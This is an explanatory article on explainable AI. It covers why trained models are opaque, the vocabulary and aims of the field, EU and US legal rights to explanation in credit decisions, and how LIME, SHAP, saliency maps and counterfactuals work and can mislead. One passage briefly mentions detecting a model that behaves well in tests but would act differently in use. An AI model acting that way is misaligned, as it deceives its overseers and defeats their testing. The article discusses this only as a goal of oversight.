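# Explainable AI and its limits: black-box models, and provenance as another ground for trust

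## What makes an AI system a black box, and what would count as explaining it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable and accurate reasons for what AI systems do. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) dates its first appearance to the expert systems of almost forty years earlier, which applied hand-written rules. It grew into a large field once machine learning had replaced such rules with models that learn from data. Many of these are black-box models, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other.

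Suppose a bank writes its lending policy by hand. It refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and anyone who missed two payments in the past year. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her, it can show her the clause it applied. Somebody chose the 40 per cent limit, presumably for a reason, and can defend or change it.

Now suppose the bank trains a neural network instead. Its engineers gather past loans, each with twenty facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The weights start out random. Training then compares the network's predictions with what really happened, computes an error L, and shifts every weight w a little in the direction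 that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative measures how much the error would change if that one weight grew slightly, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. With two inner layers of 64 units and a single output, the bank's network has 5,569 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Nobody chose their values. If one of them is −0.42, that is only because the error was lower there, so the bank has no written rule to show the applicant.

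The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how large models learn from examples instead of hand-written instructions, and how training finds the features they use internally. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us".

Learned numbers are sometimes readable, though. The American credit-scoring company FICO also trains its models, but it uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as the debt ratio or the number of late payments, by a single weight and adds up the results. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for this choice.

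A neural network does not have to be opaque. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to write the weights of small networks directly in code, without any training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, every network from the strongest agent scored 100 per cent on unseen examples. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, the agent used a version of Euclid's method, which replaces the pair with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) and repeats until the second number is zero. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. One block of three units does this step, and the network repeats the block 1,000 times. To test whether such networks are readable, the researchers had a model describe each one in at most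 200 words. A new session of the model, given only that description and the task, rebuilt networks that also scored 100 per cent.

So the opacity comes mostly from training. But the agents could write readable weights because they already knew the algorithms, and people train networks for tasks they don't know how to write algorithms for. Judging whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable is one such task, and the best network for it relied on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation. At recognising paraphrases, the agents did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

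### Secrecy, lack of skill, and mismatch

An AI system can be a "black box" for several reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) examined systems such as spam filters, card-fraud detection and credit scoring, and distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is that most people lack the technical skill to read code or statistics. The third is inherent in machine learning, which computes over a great many dimensions at once in a way that doesn't match how people reason.

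Each of them needs a different remedy. Secrecy can make even the 40 per cent rule a black box for the applicant, and it ends with disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who promises confidentiality. An applicant who cannot understand what the bank discloses also needs teaching, a plain-language translation, or an expert to help her. One of the IBM designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed complained of a system with high precision "but 67% confidence", a figure that users could not use even though nobody had hidden it. Disclosure and teaching are not enough to resolve the mismatch. The bank would have to switch to a simpler model, find methods that summarise the complicated one, or justify its decisions with something other than an explanation.

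A model can be a black box even when its weights are public. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the complete weights of its model Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion numbers that anyone may download, as Mo and Wu (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*. A person who read one number per second would need about 89,000 years to finish, and would still not know why the model gave a particular answer. The release does let outside researchers run experiments on the model's internals, which they could not do if the weights were secret.

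Much writing on language models uses "black box" to mean only that a model is kept secret. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses the term for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance in language models, uses it the same way. Kimi K3 is not a black box in this sense, though it clearly is one by Burrell's mismatch.

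Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, thinks the confusion benefits the industry. Companies choose their training data, their filters and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and they could publish all of these. Calling the systems black boxes makes these choices sound like natural mysteries. That part of the argument is hard to fault. But Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that "we know how LLMs work" because they associate words in a vast space of numbers. We can know the general method without knowing how a particular model arrives at a particular answer, and Salvaggio concedes that the way training produces specific correlations remains opaque.

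The same model can present both obstacles. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The developers had published the models' weights but withheld much of the information about how they produced them.

### The vocabulary

*Explainability* is how accurately and understandably someone can explain a system's behaviour to people. An *interpretable model*, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For other models, a separate method can produce a *post-hoc explanation* of a decision after the model has made it.

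A post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong, so researchers also use the term *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Lipton gives the example of a program that chose moves in a game. Researchers trained a second model to put the program's strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Better imitation made the sentences more natural, but nothing in the training tied them to how the program chose its moves.

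*Transparency* here means how much information about a system is available to the people who deal with it. *Provenance* is the record of where a system's data, models and code came from and what people did to them.

Authors do not keep to these meanings. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of the whole field, complain that "explainability" and "interpretability" have no consistent definitions and that some writers use them interchangeably. Liao and colleagues note a narrow sense of explainability, which covers the reasons behind a model's decisions, and a broad one, which also covers the model's data and performance. In *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why"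 it did so and what the result means to the user. In machine learning research, "interpretable" usually describes the form of the model, and the "why" comes from a post-hoc explanation, so a regulator and an engineer could both ask for interpretability and want quite different things.

### Lipton's argument

Lipton sees a more basic problem than loose vocabulary. Standard tests score a model using only its predictions and the right answers. People who also want an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out, and Lipton found that papers rarely specify what.

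If trust means confidence that a model will predict well, good test results are enough and no interpretation is needed. People who want an interpretation before they trust a model must therefore mean something more, such as confidence that it will still do well when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthma patients in the records were at lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The hospital needs an interpretation that reveals this hidden dependence on circumstances. Someone else may want hypotheses about causes to test in an experiment, and a rejected job applicant may want evidence of fair treatment, so an interpretation that helps one of them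 may be useless to the others.

The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable vary just as much. Lipton distinguishes post-hoc explanation from understanding how a model works, and divides the second into three kinds. *Simulatability* means that a person could work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and step has a plain meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it always settles on one solution.

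Linear models such as FICO's have the last property and are reputed to have all three, but Lipton disputes that reputation. Nobody can simulate a linear model with enough inputs, and its weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton suggested that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. Ten years later, the hand-written networks of Mehta and colleagues, with a median of 166 parameters at their smallest, bear that out.

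Lipton's argument is a good rebuttal to the slogan that linear models are readable and neural networks are not. It gives less guidance for a model like Kimi K3, which is too large for a person to simulate and where the open question is how much decomposability researchers can recover. But whatever a model's size, Lipton is right that anyone who calls it interpretable should say in which sense and show that it is.

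### Four questions

People may want to know different things about the same model. The applicant whom the bank's network refused may want to know why it did so. A manager may want to know how the model works in general, a regulator may ask whether it is reliable, and a potential buyer may ask how its developers made it.

Two existing lists divide in much the same way. Liao and colleagues compiled questions that users ask of AI products, grouped them into nine categories, and discussed them with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*.

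| Question | At the bank | Categories in Liao and colleagues | Types in the ICO's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Why did the network refuse this applicant? | Why; why not; what if; what would change the result; what would leave it the same | Rationale; data used in the decision |
| How does the model work in general? | Which facts count, and how do they combine? | How | Rationale, in part |
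| Is it reliable? | How often is a refusal wrong, and for whom? | Performance | Safety and performance; fairness |
| How did its developers make it? | Which past loans did they use, and who built it? | Input (training data) | Responsibility; data used in training |

The table has no row for Liao and colleagues' category on what to do with an output, or for the ICO's "impact" type, which concerns effects on people and society.

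The designers often ranked "why" near the top, especially after a surprising result. Questions about training data came up mostly when people were first deciding whether to use a system. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The designers, who all worked at one company and were speaking for their users, explained that an accuracy figure is hard to act on. Users wanted to know whether the system was good enough for their purpose, which is still a question about reliability.

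Answering one of the four questions seldom answers another, though it can help. The greatest-common-divisor network had a perfect score on numbers of up to three digits, but that test could not show how it would do on larger ones. Someone who knows how the network works can predict that it will run out of steps on (5000, 1), because (999, 1) already takes exactly 1,000 subtractions and the network has only 1,000 blocks. Nobody has such an understanding of the bank's network, so the evidence on its reliability has to come from testing and from watching what happens to the loans.

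The question of how developers made a system differs from the others because people chose the data and the starting model and could have recorded those choices at the time, for instance in a bill of materials, a structured list of a system's components. If the bank's engineers recorded that all their past loans date from years of rising house prices, a regulator has good reason to doubt the network's refusals after a crash, but the applicant still does not know why the network refused her.

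## What is explainable AI supposed to deliver, and what does the law require?

The applicant whom the bank refused is only one of the people who might want an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues observe that different projects in explainable AI serve users who want grounds for trust, developers who need to debug a model, or regulators who want someone to be accountable for it. They call these goals incompatible, which is a little strong, since one explanation can sometimes help two of these groups.

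### Six promises

Developers want to find errors, so they need a faithful account of what the model computes, which can be long and technical. A simplified account of Lipton's pneumonia model that left out the asthma effect would reassure engineers about a model that could kill people.

A doctor who uses such a model wants justified trust, because she has to decide for each patient whether to follow it. An explanation helps her only if it looks different when the model is wrong. If it makes every prediction sound sensible, it will raise her trust in the bad ones too. Only experiments with users can show which happens. She may not want to know how the model works at all. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel discussion, notes that doctors and patients often want to know that a model is reliable and adequately tested.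 The report calls this justification, as distinct from explanation.

The refused applicant wants to contest the decision or do better next time. She needs only a short answer that tells her which facts about her the bank used, so that she can correct a wrong one, and which changes would have got her the loan. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that what a person needs to see depends on the right she wants to exercise. BEUC takes up this point on behalf of European consumer organisations in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see the factors behind the decision.

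Accountability, which matters to regulators, courts and the public, requires more than explanations of individual decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one district and 15 per cent from another, and truthfully tells each refused applicant that their debts were too high. No single explanation would reveal the difference in refusal rates. A regulator needs to see how the model treats applicants overall. It also needs to know who chose the data and who approved the model, which nobody can learn from the model's weights.

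Scientists hope to learn from models that predict what science cannot yet explain, but an explanation of such a model gives them at best a hypothesis to test. It can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the world. For example, "asthma lowers the risk of death" correctly described what the pneumonia model had learned, though asthma does not itself lower that risk. Afroogh and colleagues likewise distinguish explanations in this field, which generally describe how a model works, from scientific explanations, which rest on causes, knowledge of the subject or experiment.

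The most demanding promise is that developers and safety agencies could detect dangerous behaviour in advance, to everyone else's benefit, for instance in a model that behaves well in tests but would act differently in use. They would need an explanation that also covers inputs nobody has tried, so explanations of single outputs are badly suited to the job. The Schwartz Reisman Institute compares these to snapshots of small parts of a huge structure, each of which may look flat although together they form a mountain. It adds that such partial views guarantee least in adversarial settings, where someone has a reason to hide the model's overall behaviour.

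### From printed rules to DARPA's programme

Explanations were once easy to produce, because the rules were already in the system. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, worked through several hundred if-then rules. When it asked for a fact, the doctor could type "why", and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. This showed accurately what the program was doing, but not the reason for the rule. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but MYCIN had no record of why, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who didn't already know this had to trust whoever wrote the rule.

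A neural network has no such rules to print. The US military's research agency, DARPA, planned a programme on this problem in 2015. Gunning (2016) presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that it aimed to create AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. They divided the work into three challenges: training models that are easier to explain, designing interfaces to present explanations, and finding out what makes an explanation work psychologically.

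DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, set two kinds of test problem. In one, a system had to pick out events of interest in a mixture of media. In the other, it had to learn to steer an autonomous machine through simulated missions. The final product was to be a software library for building explainable systems.

The DARPA progress briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists six questions that a user should be able to answer. Two are about a particular output: why the system did that, and why it didn't do something else. Three are about reliability: when the system succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it. The last is how to correct an error. These are an operator's questions, and DARPA was not concerned with the people affected by a system's decisions, like the refused applicant.

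*DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the programme's own retrospective, gives the original goal as enabling end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In the view of Afroogh and colleagues, the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream and models that are interpretable from the start an afterthought, even though more explainable models had been first on DARPA's list.

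They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, the programme's last years. It found that most of the explanations were shallow. The systems rarely let users explore and adapt the explanations interactively, although doing so helped users most. The review covered the whole field, so DARPA's own teams may have done better or worse.

### NIST's four principles

In September 2021 NIST published four principles for explainable AI. As NIST (2021) defines them:

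- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
- *Meaningful*: the individual user can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can meet either the second or the third principle and fail the other. If the bank gave the applicant a printout of all 5,569 weights, it would be accurate but meaningless to her. A letter that blamed her debts when the network had relied on her postcode would be clear but false. The fourth principle has little to do with explanation. It would stop the network from scoring an applicant who resembles nobody in the past loans, however well it could explain the score. Of the four, this principle is the closest to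 what the doctor wanted. All four are recommendations that NIST has no power to enforce.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The applicant has a legal claim if she lives in the EU. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person may state her view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article uses the words "right to explanation", and lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained one.

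The EU's Court of Justice settled that in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, assessed her automatically and found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Although the operator had refused her, Dun & Bradstreet owed her the explanation. The Court had held in 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily.

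The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises what the customer could demand. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The company could not simply hand over an algorithm, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

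A company that considers some of this a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A member state may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Article 22 of the GDPR may still change. The European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* that member states appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure from their draft.

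The member states agreed their position on 21 October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), their position would let a company treat a request for access to personal data as excessive if it can prove "an abusive intention". This matters because people use such requests to obtain explanations. None of it is law yet. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

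### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The first, in Article 13, falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain the system's outputs. If the bank bought its network from a software company, Article 13 would help the bank directly and the applicant only indirectly.

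Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the bank. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of the decision's main elements (the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and education, but not critical infrastructure.

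Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. BEUC points out that the GDPR therefore takes precedence where both would apply. Article 86 mainly adds protection when a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at the network's output, since the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not cover that case.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed much of this. Article 13 was due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

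It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postpones the chapter that contains Article 13 and does not mention Article 86. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so on paper the right to an explanation already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. Until then, arguably no system counts as high-risk, and an applicant who relied on Article 86 alone would risk being refused an explanation.

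The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that installs its network in November 2027 and does not change the design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, but it would still owe one under the GDPR if the decision is fully automated.

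### American notices of refusal

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score.

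The official commentary on the rule describes how a lender can find the reasons when it uses a points-based scorecard. One way is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose these three factors matter:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 5 | 28 | 23 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 30 | 18 |
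| Years in current job | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The notice would name late payments and existing debts. The lender does not have to say how or why they counted against her.

This works because a scorecard awards points for each factor separately. In a neural network, the effect of a late payment can depend on the applicant's age, her debts and every other factor, so the lender needs another way to work out how much each one contributed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a lender cannot avoid the duty by saying that its model is too complex. That statement was only guidance, but the duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation.

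In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing from Regulation B the principle that a lending policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects alone. The proposal would leave the notice requirements unchanged. But without that principle, an applicant who learns from a notice that a neutral-looking factor counts heavily against people like her can do less with the information, which is Kaminski's point in reverse.

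### A view inside the model, or usable reasons?

None of these laws requires a company to show the applicant how its model works internally. The Court of Justice thought that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. It suggested telling the applicant how different data would have changed the result, which a bank can do without examining the model's weights. For example, the bank can run its network again with her debts at 38 per cent of income instead of 45 and see whether the answer changes.

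Article 86 may require even less. The bank could perhaps comply by writing that the network put her risk of default at 32 per cent, that its officers refuse anyone above 20, and that her debts were the biggest factor. BEUC wants her to get much more information, enough to notice that the system used biased data or that nobody had validated it. It argues that a right to complain is of little use to people who cannot tell what to complain about. That is a good argument for better guidelines, but Article 86 does not mention training data or validation, whose documentation the Act covers elsewhere.

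The laws require the reasons to be true. The Court used the words "actually applied", and an American lender must name the factors that really counted in its decision. At the Schwartz Reisman Institute's panel, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto gave an example of the kind of reason that should not pass. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That explanation may fit the record of past refusals very well and still have nothing to do with why the judge refused.

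Babic's view that post-hoc explanations of black-box models are all of this kind goes too far for the simplest ones. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts at 38 per cent, anyone with access to the network can run it to check the claim. "The principal reason was your debts" is much harder to check, because two reasonable methods of dividing responsibility among twenty interacting facts can rank different facts first. Regulation B accepts more than one method even for a scorecard, and the Court of Justice did not prescribe any.

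## How do methods that explain single decisions work, and when do they mislead?

A bank that owes an applicant reasons can choose among several explanation methods, since the law doesn't prescribe one. LIME and SHAP are *feature attribution* methods, which give each input a share of the credit for an output. Saliency maps do the same for the pixels of an image. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes uses of all four in medical research, from reading scans to predicting blood glucose. Saliency maps require access to the model's weights, while the other three only require running the model on new inputs.

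### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model that is complicated overall may behave simply near one particular case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. To explain the applicant's refusal, a program would:

1. create several thousand altered copies of her data;
2. run the bank's network on each copy and note the score;
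3. weight each copy by how closely it resembles her real data;
4. fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted scores, and report its coefficients.

With text, the copies are the same document with random words deleted. With images, they are the same picture with random patches greyed out.

Formally, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network and x is the applicant's data. L measures how badly g fits the network near her. It adds up the squared gaps between their scores over all the copies z, each multiplied by its closeness weight πₓ(z):

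L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of the model g. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model with more than K inputs, so the program picks the best local fit among models small enough for a person to read.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on readable models that used at most ten words for any prediction, so the words behind each prediction were already known. LIME found over 90 per cent of those words on average. But nobody can run the same check on a model whose reasons are unknown.

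Someone also has to decide what counts as close. Suppose the network treats all incomes from £25,000 to £35,000 alike and gives a much higher score above that. The coefficient for income will be zero if the copies stay within £2,000 of the applicant's £30,000, but income will look important if they range over £10,000 either way. The copies are also generated at random, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty that LIME users tend to overlook.

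Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. A straight line may fit the network badly even near the case being explained, though the program can measure how badly. The chosen units may also be unable to express the real reason. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches will reveal that.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley's method to a model's inputs. It gives each input a share of the difference between the model's output for one person and the average output for a reference group.

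Suppose for simplicity that the bank's model uses only income and debts, and outputs the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. Her output is 0.40, and the bank lends at 0.60 or above. To find out what the model would do without using her debts, a program keeps her income, replaces her debts with those of people from the reference group, one person at a time, and averages the outputs. The reference group could be group A, everyone who applied, or group B, the applicants who only just got a loan and who earn more than she does.

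| Facts fixed at her values | Average output with group A | Average output with group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Debts | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With group A, adding her income first raises the output by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70. Adding it after her debts raises the output by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.40. Income's Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.15. Adding her debts first lowers the output by 0.20, and adding them after her income lowers it by 0.30, so their Shapley value is −0.25. The two values add up to −0.10, the change from 0.50 to 0.40.

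For any number of inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values, so the second bracket is the change in that average when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half. The bank's real network has twenty inputs and about a million sets, so in practice programs estimate the sum from a sample.

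Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value formula has three desirable properties. The inputs' values add up to the gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction, a missing input gets a value of zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's value does not fall.

With group B, the formula gives −0.10 each for income and debts, so the applicant's income now counts against her, although neither she nor the model has changed.

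Both results are correct, because they compare her with different groups. Her income does not explain why she scored 0.40 when the average applicant in group A scored 0.50. But it is lower than the incomes in group B, the people who just got a loan, and that is part of why she scored below them. Neither calculation shows what would happen if she earned more. A raise might still get her the loan, so it could be a mistake to read "+0.15" as "my income is fine".

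The choice of group also has legal consequences. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two examples of how a lender can find its principal reasons, and they compare the applicant with these same two groups. A bank would name only her debts if it used group A, but would add her income if it used group B. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a comparison close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused her instead of approving her. That seems right, but lenders don't necessarily do it. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for these notices and illustrated it with a much stronger reference applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

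In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex models, and in April 2026 it adopted its proposal to remove the principle on unequal effects from Regulation B. As Shanklin and colleagues note, lenders must still give accurate reasons in the notices.

The reference group is only one of the choices behind a SHAP value. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared several versions, found that they give very different results, and concluded that this makes the claim to a unique solution meaningless. Some versions give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose the bank's model ignores postcodes, but people in the applicant's postcode tend to earn little. If a program fills in missing incomes only from people who share her postcode, "knowing" the postcode lowers the expected output, so the program attributes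 part of the result to the postcode. Drawing missing values from everyone avoids this, but the program may then run the model on unrealistic people, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

A single reference person is simpler, but choosing one is hard. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common choice of setting every input to zero, because zero may have no special meaning. If a dataset codes men as 0 and women as 1, swapping the codes can change the attributions. Attributions also depend on which of the model's outputs they explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the sign of an attribution and the most important input can differ between a model's probability, its log-odds (another scale for the same probability) and its final yes or no.

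### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map uses the same kind of derivative as training, but takes it with respect to the pixels of an image. For each pixel x, it computes ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a label such as "bird" would change if x changed slightly. The map shows the pixels with the largest derivatives brightest.

These raw gradients look noisy, so researchers invented variants. *Integrated Gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it moves back through the network. *GradCAM* uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarse heat map. Researchers often judged the results by eye, and a map that outlined the bird seemed good.

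Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how unreliable saliency maps can be. They took trained networks, including Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This erased everything the networks had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed completely.

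Randomising the layers changed the plain gradient and GradCAM maps. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, gave almost the same maps as before. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, so someone who looked only at the outline would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the randomising began.

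In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels, but on new images they did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. This is probably because the method largely reproduces the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

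*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the fair objection that, in a picture with one main object, a map that outlines the object may look right for any model. The paper put two objects in each picture and trained separate models to classify one or the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then picked out the correct object, and their maps for a random network looked clearly different. So the original test shows that a convincing map is poor evidence by itself, but not that guided backpropagation is always useless.

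Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image model and took the large change in the maps after randomisation as a sign that the maps show what the model uses in the image. That interpretation is generous, because a map that passes the test depends on the weights in some way but can still misrepresent how the model uses the image.

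### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The Court of Justice made a similar suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A program can find such statements by searching for altered data x′ that

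minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.60

where d is a measure of distance from the applicant's real data x. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world" in which she gets the loan, a term they take from philosophy.

Several such statements can be true at once. Perhaps the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, or with debt repayments at 38 per cent of her income instead of 45. Which change is smaller depends on how the program compares pounds with percentage points. It could divide each change by the typical spread among applicants. If that spread is £20,000 for income and 10 points for debts, the distances are 0.75 and 0.70, and the bank would tell her about her debts. If the spread for debts is only 5 points, the debt distance doubles to 1.40, and the bank would tell her about her income instead. For this reason Wachter and colleagues recommend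 giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts they can change.

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be poor advice, because by definition it changes some inputs and holds all the others constant, which may be impossible in real life. The applicant repays £13,500 a year, which is 45 per cent of her £30,000 income. If her income rose to about £35,500, the same repayments would be only 38 per cent of it, and she would qualify, as long as the higher income did not itself count against her. The bank's statement about £45,000 would therefore overstate the raise she needs by more than £9,000. Wachter and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of causes in the world, which makes it easy to apply but also limits what it can tell people.

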